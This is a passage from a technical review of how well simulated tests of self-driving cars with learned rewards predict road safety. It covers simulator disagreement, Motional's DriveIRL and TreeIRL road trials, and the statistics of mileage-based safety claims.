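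Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison with a full-size self-driving car at a closed test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. They ran many cases in the LGSVL simulator and repeated some of them on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

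Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 8 and 15 runs. They suggest that simulation is a good way to choose which cases to try on a track, but simulated passes that are wrong about one time in fifteen are not reliable enough to support a safety claim.

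Errors in simulated tests can lead engineers to choose the wrong reward. After a false alarm, they may raise a penalty that was already high enough and end up with a car that brakes unnecessarily. If the car passes in simulation but would be unsafe on real streets, they have no reason to raise a penalty that is too low.

### How a simulator can fool the reward

The examples so far assumed a sound reward in an inaccurate simulated world. A simulator can also distort the reward itself, if the reward takes rendered images as input or is learned from people driving among scripted cars. The cases below are hypothetical but follow from how the methods work.

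A reward learned from video, like the one in RELACS, has to detect bad events from the images. The 2017 version of CARLA deleted pedestrians when a car hit them, so a reward trained on its videos could learn to treat a pedestrian's disappearance as the sign of a collision. It would then miss a real collision, in which the pedestrian stays in view.

Adversarial imitation has a more serious version of this problem if the human drives come from real cameras and the policy's drives come from a simulator. The discriminator can distinguish them by image texture, however good the driving is. If it assigns every simulated step a 1% probability of being human, each step earns a reward of about −4.6, which again makes an early crash score better than a long drive. Recording the human drives in the same simulator avoids this problem.

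When people demonstrate driving in the same simulator, the scripted traffic creates a different risk. If the simulated cars always brake when someone pulls out in front of them, the demonstrators would soon notice and start pulling out into very small gaps. A reward fitted to their driving would hardly penalise small gaps. On a real street the same people would have waited, because they know some drivers aren't paying attention.

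Scripted drivers can also cause a policy to learn the wrong behavior even when its reward is correct. If the other car always brakes in time, pulling out never causes a collision, so even a large collision penalty does not discourage it. The penalty likewise had no effect at the stop sign in a simulator without hedges.

A team can check for the image problem by replaying one drive with different textures and vehicle models. If the total reward changes much, the reward function depends on the rendering. To check whether the fitted weights depend on how other cars behave, the team could collect new demonstrations in less cooperative traffic and see whether the weights change.

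### When simulators disagree

If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one of them must differ from reality, so comparing simulators can reveal errors without a real car. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians and involves no learned reward. The test scene had only one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

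The team searched each simulator for safety violations, meaning collisions or near misses in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian, and then ran the same cases in the other simulator. Of 229 violations found in PreScan, only 78 (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of the others the system detected the pedestrian, and in the remaining 106 the car and pedestrian did not come close to each other. Of 236 violations found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. The only pattern that held in both simulators was that the system did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more. Without a real test, nobody can tell which simulator was more accurate where their results differed.

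Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, found similar disagreement among three simulators that researchers often use to test lane keeping. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same driving system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. When the team searched for roads that cause failures in a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures also occurred in the other simulators. Searching with two simulators together raised the share to 70%.

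Failures that recur in several simulators are better candidates for a real test than failures that appear in only one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone, but those failures occurred in a digital twin, which is a third simulation. Simulators can share a mistake, such as modeling all traffic as patient and attentive, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement with a road test. Agreement on a pass is especially weak evidence, because a hazard that no simulator includes can't cause a failure in any of them.

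### What 235 studies measured

The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues is a mapping study, which classifies research instead of pooling its results. The team selected 235 of 4,195 publications that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 studies.

Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) aimed to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 76 of those also measured it. The other 56 only measured it. Eighty-four studies focused only on perception, and 51 focused only on the scenario. Seven studies examined localisation, but none made it their main concern.

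The team also sorted the measurements into four families: what the sensors register, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies (26%) reported measurements from more than one family. Nine covered at least three families, and three of those studies covered all four. Only 34 studies reported any safety outcome.

A study that reports only one family of measures can't trace a difference between simulated and real streets from its cause to its effect. For example, showing that simulated camera images have become closer to real ones doesn't establish that the car drives any differently or that fewer test results are wrong. Reporting several families isn't enough either, because a study can measure both image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. The mapping study could not determine how many studies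 had tested this.

The selection covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out whatever companies have measured but not published. The counts measure how much research there is on each subject, not how well any method works.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the same system drives matching scenarios in simulation and in reality. Such a benchmark would report how often both tests pass, both fail, or only one fails, with separate figures for cases close to the limit. Sim2Val combines paired results like these with further simulation to improve estimates of real-world performance. Such pairs are scarce for learned rewards because few have been used to drive a real car. TreeIRL's reward is one of the few.

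### Recorded errors and small vehicles

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) studied how well a policy's errors on recorded data predict its driving. They tested 82 variants of an imitation-trained policy in CARLA. The best existing measure, the distance between the final points of the planned and recorded paths, correlated at about 0.61 with the driving score.

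The team proposed weighting errors more heavily where the policy is uncertain. For each recorded situation, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and calculated the variance u of its outputs. They then multiplied the error by u raised to a chosen power before averaging, which increased the correlation to 0.69.

One real-world test used a small indoor robot that encountered traffic lights and moving toys. The other used a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian walkway, with five turns and three people crossing. Neither test used a road or a full-size car. Indoors, the weighted error again predicted driving better than the alternatives. Outdoors, it was the best predictor of success rate, but the ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better.

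The study compares recordings with driving in the same setting, so it doesn't measure how far CARLA is from a street. It does extend Premise 4 to the checks themselves, because the best measure in CARLA was not the best for every purpose outdoors, even at walking-path scale. A team that uses CARLA to choose how to validate a learned reward should expect to check that choice too. Aich and colleagues also note that CARLA did not simulate potholes or brick surfaces, which had a major effect on their outdoor car.

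### Calibration and randomised physics

Calibration means measuring the real vehicle, sensors or traffic and adjusting the simulator to match. The small-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows why it has to be thorough. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. The simulated car's average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The team suspects the calibration relied on right turns, which would explain why the simulation matched those much better.

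But these errors did little harm in the driving test. When the lidar system had exact obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths differed by 0.25 metres on the team's measure, compared with 1.37 metres when it relied on its sensors. The controller probably corrected the car's course as it went. For this car and this task, calibrating the steering further would have helped less than simulating the sensors better, though that might not be true of a full-size car braking on ice.

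A team can train the policy under many different values for properties such as grip, the car's mass and steering response, instead of finding the right value for each. These values might change from one episode to the next, as in the Tartu team's use of hidden variation in the steering. The policy then has to learn to work out how the car is responding from the way it moves.

Randomised physics works only if the variation covers how the real car behaves. Varying the small car's turning radius by 20% either way would give a range of 0.78 to 1.18 metres, which includes its real right turns but not its left turns. A wider range would include both, but if the simulator always used the same radius in both directions, training would still never include a car that turns differently to each side.

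Little evidence from real vehicles supports this approach in tests of automated driving. The mapping study includes 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap. Only 13 of them worked on transferring a driving policy or controller from simulation to a real vehicle, and five of those 13 used reinforcement learning.

### Reconstructed scenes and virtual traffic

Another 28 studies rebuilt scenes or traffic from driving recordings, crash reports, maps or similar records. Fremont and colleagues' team, for example, drove around a real test site collecting lidar and camera data, turned the lidar data into a 3D model and covered it with textures made from the photographs. The 62.5% and 93.3% agreement rates therefore show what a careful reconstruction can achieve, at least for one junction and one kind of pedestrian. The team didn't repeat the tests with a generic junction, so it is unclear how much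 the reconstruction contributed to those rates.

Reconstruction works best close to the recorded drive. If the policy takes a different path, the simulator has to generate views that no camera recorded and reactions that no driver had. Reinforcement learning is likely to take the car off the recorded path, since it tries behaviour that the recorded drivers avoided. Even a reconstruction that matches its recordings perfectly may therefore be a poor place to train a policy with a learned reward.

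The largest group, with 56 studies, combines simulation with real equipment. In the most common version, a real car drives on a track or an empty road among virtual traffic. Researchers don't have to model the car's steering or brakes, and they can test collisions with virtual pedestrians without injuring anyone.

The small-car results suggest that using a real car isn't enough if all its sensor data are simulated. On the difficult course, the camera system failed all five runs in that kind of test, as it did in full simulation, but had no trouble in fully real tests. Tests that added virtual objects to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as fully real tests on every course.

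The team tracked the real car with motion-capture cameras and kept a simulated copy in the same position. The simulator rendered only the virtual objects, as seen from the copy. The software drew these objects over the real camera image. For the depth sensor, it kept the shorter of the real and simulated distances at each point, so that a virtual obstacle could hide what was behind it.

The match was close, but the lidar system left its lane at slightly different times and places than in the fully real runs. The obstacles also stood still, whereas virtual cars and pedestrians would have to move and react, and a script or a model would control them, as in any other simulator. Such tests also need a real vehicle and run no faster than real time, so they are better suited to checking a finished policy than to training one over millions of steps.

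## Learned rewards driven both in simulation and on public roads

The most direct test of Premise 4 is to run the same planner, with the same learned reward, in a simulator and then in real traffic. Few teams have done this. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the overwhelming majority of reinforcement learning studies in driving are done only in simulation. The most complete comparison comes from Motional, which tests self-driving cars in Las Vegas, and covers two generations of its planners.

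### DriveIRL

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the earlier planner, DriveIRL. It chooses a path in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A hand-written safety filter removes risky paths. It asks whether the car could follow a path for one second, then brake firmly, and still stay 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard.
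3. A small neural network, fitted by maximum-entropy IRL, scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

The team trained the network on three-fifths of 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas and used the rest for validation and testing. The data left out lane changes, so the network mainly learned how to follow traffic. Before matching each human drive to the closest generated path, the team filtered out paths that might be unsafe. Without this filter, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Much of the scorer's caution therefore came from how the team filtered the training examples, not just from the human drivers.

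On 3,000 test scenes with replayed traffic, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.003 without the safety filter and 0.001 with it. The simulator moved the car exactly along its planned path, without modelling the steering or brakes.

The road trials took place on the Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no such takeovers. On the remaining stretches, the driver had to take over for other reasons, such as construction zones. The trials showed that the planner could cope with heavy traffic, but they were too short to show that the filter helped. If the filter had made no difference, a 6.9-mile drive would have had about a 21% chance of passing without a takeover for undesired behaviour.

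Baidu tested a planner with a learned reward on public roads before DriveIRL. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) fitted the reward by comparing each human path with randomly generated ones from the same scene. They reported good performance in simulation and on public roads. Motional's claim that DriveIRL was first is limited to dense urban traffic.

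### TreeIRL

DriveIRL's generator proposes much the same range of speeds in every scene, so most of its paths brake or accelerate too much for the situation. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

The search looks eight seconds ahead in steps of half a second. At each step it can choose among five values of jerk, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. It explores a tiny fraction of them by repeating the following routine 400 times:

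1. Start from the present and follow actions that have scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an untried action, add it to the tree.
3. Estimate how the drive would continue from there, using a standard car-following formula.
4. Update the average score of every action along the way.

The scores come from a hand-written cost. Leaving out the terms for keeping a gap and for stopping in the right place, and a small bonus for driving within 0.5 metres per second of the speed limit, it is

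cost = 0.05 × jerk² + 0.2 × acceleration² + 0.1 × |speed limit − speed| + 10 × (impact speed)²

The last term applies only if the car would reach the vehicle ahead or pass a point where it should stop, such as a red light.

The search passes up to 100 promising paths to a learned scorer, which the team fitted to 1,360 hours of human driving by maximum-entropy IRL. The scorer picks the path that looks most human. All the paths follow the centre of the lane and differ only in speed, so the learned reward controls braking and acceleration but not steering.

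### Three tests of the same planners

The team compared TreeIRL with an updated DriveIRL, DriveIRL-Safe (which adds the safety filter), and the tree search alone, which follows its own top path without a learned scorer.

The nuPlan test used 7,051 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Las Vegas. The next test used Object Sim, a commercial simulator from Applied Intuition, to run Motional's whole driving system with detailed vehicle physics. Its 717 scenarios, each 30 seconds long, came from situations that had been difficult for Motional's cars on the road. Finally, the planners drove Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver at the wheel.

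| Measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan: at-fault collisions per scene | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| nuPlan: the same, in 134 difficult cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Full system: front collisions per run | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Road: miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Road: miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
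| Road: safety takeovers, from the two rows above | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |

In nuPlan, DriveIRL and TreeIRL looked equally safe. In the full-system simulation, DriveIRL had about 36 front collisions and TreeIRL about 22. On the road, the safety driver had to take over from DriveIRL 12.5 times as often per mile as from TreeIRL.

The tie in nuPlan may be partly due to rounding. A collision rate of 0.01 in 7,051 scenes can mean anything from 36 to 105 collisions, so one planner could have had almost three times as many as the other. The difference also appeared in nuPlan's difficult cut-ins, where another car pulls in just ahead, but these make up less than 2% of the scenes, too few to affect the average much.

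On public roads, TreeIRL's safety advantage over DriveIRL is about one order of magnitude when takeovers of all kinds are counted. Tomov and colleagues describe it as close to two orders of magnitude, which is true of one kind of takeover, where the driver stepped in to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. These takeovers happened 25 times in DriveIRL's 64.3 miles and never in TreeIRL's 268.4. All of DriveIRL's takeovers involved a vehicle ahead, a cut-in or a traffic light, compared with only four of TreeIRL's 15, all at traffic lights.

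The mileage is small, but the difference between these two planners is too large to be due to chance. If takeovers happen independently, the 95% range is roughly 1.1 to 2.0 miles per takeover for DriveIRL and 11 to 32 for TreeIRL, which leaves TreeIRL's rate uncertain by a factor of about three. The true ranges are probably wider, since one awkward junction or one nervous driver can cause several takeovers.

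The comfort results partly reversed on the road. In the full-system simulation, DriveIRL gave the smoother ride, with 0.18 brake taps (sudden jabs of the brake) per run against 0.22 for TreeIRL. On the road, DriveIRL had a brake tap every 0.43 miles, while TreeIRL had one every 1.11 miles. The people on board also flagged jerky driving about twice as often per mile with DriveIRL. But DriveIRL still did better on mild uncomfortable braking, which software judged from the car's motion.

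The team thinks takeovers were the main reason for DriveIRL's worse comfort on the road, because a driver who takes over usually brakes hard. Takeovers could account for all 15 harsh-braking events that the software found, but probably not for all of DriveIRL's roughly 150 brake taps. If each takeover caused one tap, about 105 would remain, or one every 0.6 miles.

### Why the gap was wider on the road

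Part of the gap arises because simulator tests count collisions, while road tests count takeovers by a safety driver, who steps in before a collision happens and sometimes when none was coming. Tomov and colleagues resimulated the takeovers and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a crash.

Unnecessary takeovers can't easily explain the whole gap. At TreeIRL's rate, DriveIRL would have had three or four takeovers in its 64.3 miles, so about 41 of its 45 would have to be unnecessary, and all of TreeIRL's necessary. The resimulations are also imperfect evidence, because the recorded traffic comes from a drive in which the human took control, and can't show how other drivers would have responded if the car had carried on. Still, the drivers' judgement may have widened the gap, particularly if they knew which planner was running and trusted DriveIRL less.

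Near misses would be a better simulated counterpart to takeovers. In nuPlan's difficult cut-ins, the shortest projected time to a collision averaged 0.67 seconds for DriveIRL and 1.01 seconds for TreeIRL. A passenger would notice that difference even in scenes where neither car hit anything.

Both simulators replayed recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car. This could have distorted the comparison in either direction, since a real driver might abandon a cut-in on seeing the car approach, or might cut in because the car left a large gap. The simulated runs were also short and started from a recorded position and speed, so a planner that tends to follow too closely had little time to get into a dangerous situation.

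The choice of scenarios matters too. Judging by the average speeds, each planner drove roughly 110 miles in the 717 full-system runs, with a front collision about every three miles for DriveIRL and every five for TreeIRL. On the road, DriveIRL needed takeovers more often than it had crashed in simulation, while TreeIRL needed them much less often than it had crashed. Collisions and takeovers are different events, but the comparison suggests that no single correction factor would convert these simulated results into road results.

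Delay is another possible cause. Other software processes each planner's path before it reaches the steering and brakes, and Motional chose whichever of two programs suited each planner better. The one used with DriveIRL took 73 milliseconds on average and sometimes more than 200. The lighter one used with TreeIRL took about 15 milliseconds when the team timed it on DriveIRL's paths. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres in the average difference between them. But DriveIRL-Safe used the same slow program as DriveIRL and went 6.76 miles between takeovers, so delay can't be the main reason for DriveIRL's poor record.

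### How much credit the learned scorer deserves

The large gap between DriveIRL and TreeIRL is weak evidence about learned rewards, because both planners have one. The main change was in the generated paths the planner chooses from. The team also adjusted how it matched human drives to those paths, giving more weight to speed and to the first moments of each path.

Comparing TreeIRL with the search alone is more informative. Both use the same search and the same software after it, but only TreeIRL has a learned scorer. Each had 15 takeovers on the road, TreeIRL over 268.4 miles and the search alone over 115.8. The scorer therefore seems to have cut the takeover rate by more than half. If it had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to TreeIRL would occur about 2% of the time.

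The scorer's effect on comfort is less clear. People on board flagged jerky driving 41 times with the search alone and 20 times with TreeIRL, even though TreeIRL drove farther. But the car recorded brake taps at almost the same rate, one every 1.08 and 1.11 miles respectively. The people on board may have noticed something that brake taps don't capture, or the planner's reputation may have influenced their impressions.

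Some of the safety comes from the search. In the full-system simulation, both planners that use the search ran red lights in about 1% of runs, compared with 4% for both versions of DriveIRL. This fits the hand-written cost function, under which the car should stop at red lights.

These results are good evidence that a learned reward can improve an already competent planner, but they don't show that the reward would be safe to use by itself. The scorer only chose among paths already selected using a hand-written cost, and nobody used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Tomov and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written cost with a learned reward, and a road test of that version would be a much more informative test of the reward.

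### Planners that never reached the road

Motional tested three more planners in nuPlan and dropped them before the road tests. One was its own version of Gigaflow, the self-play system trained on a hand-written reward. This version left the drivable area in 11% of scenes and scored 0.38 for comfort, compared with 1% and 0.98 for TreeIRL.

Motional's poor result is weak evidence against Gigaflow itself. Motional had to rebuild the system from its published description because the code and trained network weren't available, so differences in the copy or its training may explain the result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported that the original beat the best previous planner on nuPlan.

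Dropping planners early also limits what the road tests can show about simulation. All four planners that reached the road had done well in nuPlan. Without road results for the rejected planners, nobody can tell whether their nuPlan results predicted how they would drive on the road.

Neither of Motional's simulators was CARLA, so the sizes of these gaps can't be applied to CARLA scores. The comparison was also limited to Las Vegas, the source of the road tests, the simulated scenes and DriveIRL's original training data. *DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023) says Motional released that data as part of nuPlan. Still, an average score in CARLA could easily mislead in the same way the nuPlan average did.

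### From CARLA to a real van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a rare paired test involving CARLA in *Sim2Real-AD*. They trained policies in Town 2 with rewards based on vision-language models, then used them to drive a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without further training on real data.

In CARLA, the policies first learned from an exact bird's-eye view, which a real van doesn't have. The team therefore wrote software that labels each part of a front-camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and projects the labels onto the ground. The last part of the policies' training used views built this way from CARLA's images. The policies also learned to output a desired curve and speed, which the van's own controller could carry out after about 30 minutes of calibration.

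The reconstructed view is crude. In CARLA, its overlap with the true positions was 0.35 for the road and less than 0.01 for vehicles and pedestrians, where 1 is a perfect match.

Two policies drove the van. One was trained with VLM-RL, whose reward compares the scene with a fixed pair of sentences. The other was trained with DriveVLM-RL, which adds a larger model that describes specific dangers when a detector spots them. Both rewards also contain hand-written terms.

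| Test | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Town 2 routes | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Van, following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Van, passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Van, stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

As with Motional's planners, a small difference in simulation became a large one on the road. But the tasks differed, and Huang and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates directly. The CARLA routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, and most failures were collisions or red-light violations. The van performed isolated manoeuvres on simple roads at one site on one day, at no more than 15 km/h. In four CARLA towns where it hadn't trained, the DriveVLM-RL policy completed at most 10% of its routes, so its results in the van don't show that it could drive around a city.

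Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two systems in the van to their rewards, since the systems were otherwise the same. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they trained only one adapted policy per reward.

In a check on recorded images, the DriveVLM-RL policy lowered its requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian appeared, which raises a further doubt. Both speeds are far above the van's limit. The check used single frames, so the policy may have reacted more strongly as the van got closer. The van's control program also included an emergency brake for nearby obstacles. Both policies had this brake, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does make it harder to credit the policy for any particular stop.

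The team also trained a policy on a hand-written reward. It succeeded on 6 of 30 routes in CARLA, the same as VLM-RL, but the team did not try it in the van. The road test therefore can't show whether either learned reward is better than a hand-written one.

### Four hundred drives with hand-written rewards

An earlier study has many more paired results, though its rewards were hand-written. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in CARLA to steer from camera images, with a reward for following a reference path. They tested ten types of model in a full-size car on nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres, in more than 400 drives. A separate controller held the speed, which was between 15 and 30 km/h. The main measure was the share of the distance driven without the safety driver taking over.

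The team found that simulated results were "a poor predictor of real-world performance". Among policies that drove decently in CARLA, a higher simulated score was little help in predicting which would do better on the road. Simulation may still have been useful for rejecting bad policies, which is also how Motional used nuPlan.

Some of the mismatch was unavoidable. Training included no moving cars or pedestrians, but the test roads had both, so the safety driver sometimes had to take over for reasons unrelated to steering. The results were also noisy, but the policy trained with the least variety in weather and image quality still did worst on the road. Randomising the car's physics, including its steering response and delays, gave disappointing results that the team could not explain.

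### Newer attempts

Other teams are moving from simulation towards the road but haven't yet published paired results of this kind. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a self-play policy that has driven a small fleet of cars in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road shown in a demonstration video. Its training used no human demonstrations, so its reward can't have come from them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* comes from a Tartu team that also aims to put a self-play policy on real streets.

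*PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a tool that runs policies made for CARLA on input from other simulators or real sensors. When the researchers fed one policy real recordings from nuScenes, it steered correctly through a left turn but output so little throttle that a car would barely have moved. They have not yet tried the tool on a physical vehicle.

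## How much driving a safety claim needs

In 268.4 miles on Las Vegas roads, TreeIRL's safety driver never had to take over to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. But a planner that needed such a takeover every 150 miles on average would still have about a one in six chance of driving 268.4 miles without one. Premise 5 holds only if there was enough driving to make luck an unlikely explanation, and the amount needed depends on the failure rate claimed.

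### Safety as a rate

A checkable safety claim includes a kind of harm, a rate per kilometre or per hour, and the area and conditions where the rate applies, for example "fewer than one injury per 2 million kilometres on these streets, in daylight and dry weather". Engineers call the area and conditions the *operational design domain*. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain.

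A benchmark score can't be converted into a rate of harm, such as injuries per mile. On Bench2Drive, a car that runs a stop sign on every fourth route and a car that hits a pedestrian on every tenth route both average 95 if they finish every route and do nothing else wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car fails λ times per kilometre on average and that its failures are independent of one another. Its chance of driving d kilometres without a failure is e^(−λd). The highest rate that a faultless drive leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a drive would have only a 5% chance of happening:

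e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d

By the *rule of three*, a drive of d kilometres without a failure rules out failure rates above three per d kilometres.

Bench2Drive's 220 routes of about 150 metres add up to 33 kilometres. A car that completed them all without a fault would show only that it fails less than once every 11 kilometres. A car that fails once every 20 kilometres on average would complete them all without a fault about 19% of the time. For TreeIRL, the same calculation rules out only rates above about one takeover for a vehicle ahead every 90 miles.

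The 33 kilometres may be unusually hard, since each route contains a hazard, so failures could be counted per hazard instead of per kilometre. Encountering 220 hazards without a failure excludes failure rates above 3/220, or about 1.4% per hazard. If a car in the target city met a comparable hazard every 10 kilometres, that would mean less than one failure every 730 kilometres. This is a much stronger result than one every 11 kilometres, but it requires knowing how often such hazards occur in the city, and it assumes that the 220 routes are typical of them. Driving the same routes again would not provide evidence on either point.

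Human drivers fail far less often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses US rates for 2013 from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The table converts these rates to kilometres and applies the rule of three.

| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | One event per | Faultless distance needed to match the rate | The same in full runs of Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
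| Reported crash | 190 | 850,000 km | 2.5 million km | 77,000 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 2.1 million km | 6.3 million km | 190,000 |
| Death | 1.09 | 148 million km | 442 million km | 13 million |

These benchmarks are rough. Many minor crashes go unreported, and including an estimate of them doubles the crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, so a new car has to match a changing standard. The figures also cover all US roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, but a claim about a city taxi service needs the rate for cars on the same streets.

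### Why road testing alone can't settle it

The table's distance for deaths, 275 million miles, is Kalra and Paddock's best-known result. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the distance needed rises by 58%, to about 435 million miles. A car only as safe as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of passing the zero-death test. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe 74% of the time. The test would therefore fail many cars that are safer than the average human driver.

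Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a death rate rather than only set a limit on it. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so getting within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a car's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the car is safer.

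Crashes are common enough to make some road tests feasible. The fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor crashes and still be prone to rare high-speed collisions.

Changing the software makes the problem worse because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, the change can require new evidence. If a team refits its reward function and trains a new policy, the miles driven by the old policy may provide little evidence about the new one. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that road tests expose the public to the failures the tests are meant to find.

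In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the SystemSafety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the calculation with colleagues argues that judging a car by its mileage alone is unrealistic. Nobody builds a car without taking precautions, so it is better to calculate how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car. Suppose a car crashes either once every 10 million kilometres or once every 100,000, and it has driven 300,000 kilometres without a crash.

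| Chance of the higher crash rate before the drive | Chance after the drive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 32% |

The approach helps a team that already has good evidence, but it makes much of the argument depend on the starting figure. For a car trained on a learned reward, that figure would have to come from checks on the reward, the design of the car's safety systems and simulated tests, so any weakness in the other four premises would weaken it too. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

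### Why more simulated driving isn't enough

Simulators can cover these distances easily. Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion kilometres in one training run. Its policy, which learned from a hand-written reward, averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on Gigaflow's own maps. That is nominally at least 3.5 times as far as US drivers travel between reported crashes.

The error in such a figure has two parts:

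simulated estimate − road rate = (simulated estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − road rate)

The part in the first brackets is statistical error, which comes from the limited number of incidents and halves when the distance is quadrupled. The part in the second brackets is the simulator's error, which comes from things like unrealistic tyres, drivers or sensors. More driving in the same simulator doesn't change it.

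Suppose the simulated rate is one incident per 3 million kilometres. Another 1.6 billion simulated kilometres would produce about 530 incidents, enough to measure that rate to within 9%. If the same car had an incident every 100,000 kilometres on real streets, the simulated rate would be 30 times too low, but its narrow margin of error would make it look trustworthy.

Gigaflow's results suggest that errors of this size are possible. The policy's rate of avoidable collisions in Waymax was more than 3,000 times its incident rate on Gigaflow's own maps. Even if harder scenes explain much of that difference, a small change in the assumptions about traffic could easily matter more than another billion kilometres of simulated driving.

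### Estimating the rate of rare events

Most simulated kilometres are uneventful, so researchers often concentrate on dangerous situations. *Importance sampling* does this in a way that still gives a rate. The researcher makes dangerous situations more common in the test than in real traffic, then gives each result a weight to correct for it:

crash rate = (1/n) × Σ w × crash, where w = (real probability of the situation) / (its probability in the test)

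Here n is the number of simulated runs, and "crash" is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not.

Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 10,000 junction crossings, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 crossings. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes, and ordinary simulation would need about 9.6 million crossings to produce them.

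If the researcher instead has someone run the light in half of the simulated crossings, the car meets about 1,000 such drivers in 2,000 crossings and crashes about 100 times. Each crash has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one crash per 100,000 crossings. The margin of error is about 19%. Without the added red-light runners, the researcher would need to simulate about 10 million crossings to get the same margin.

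The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how common they are. If drivers actually run the light once in 2,000 crossings, the estimate is five times too low, and no amount of simulation will reveal the error. Ordinary crossings have a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected crash in one of them would multiply the estimate by about 100. That would be a useful warning, but if such crashes are rare, the 2,000 simulated crossings will probably not include one.

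Two learned rewards can train cars to fail in different situations, so a test comparing them has to cover the likely failures of both cars. For example, a test that concentrates on other drivers running red lights may measure one car's crash rate well but miss most of the crashes of a second car that tends to squeeze past cyclists.

### Searching for failures

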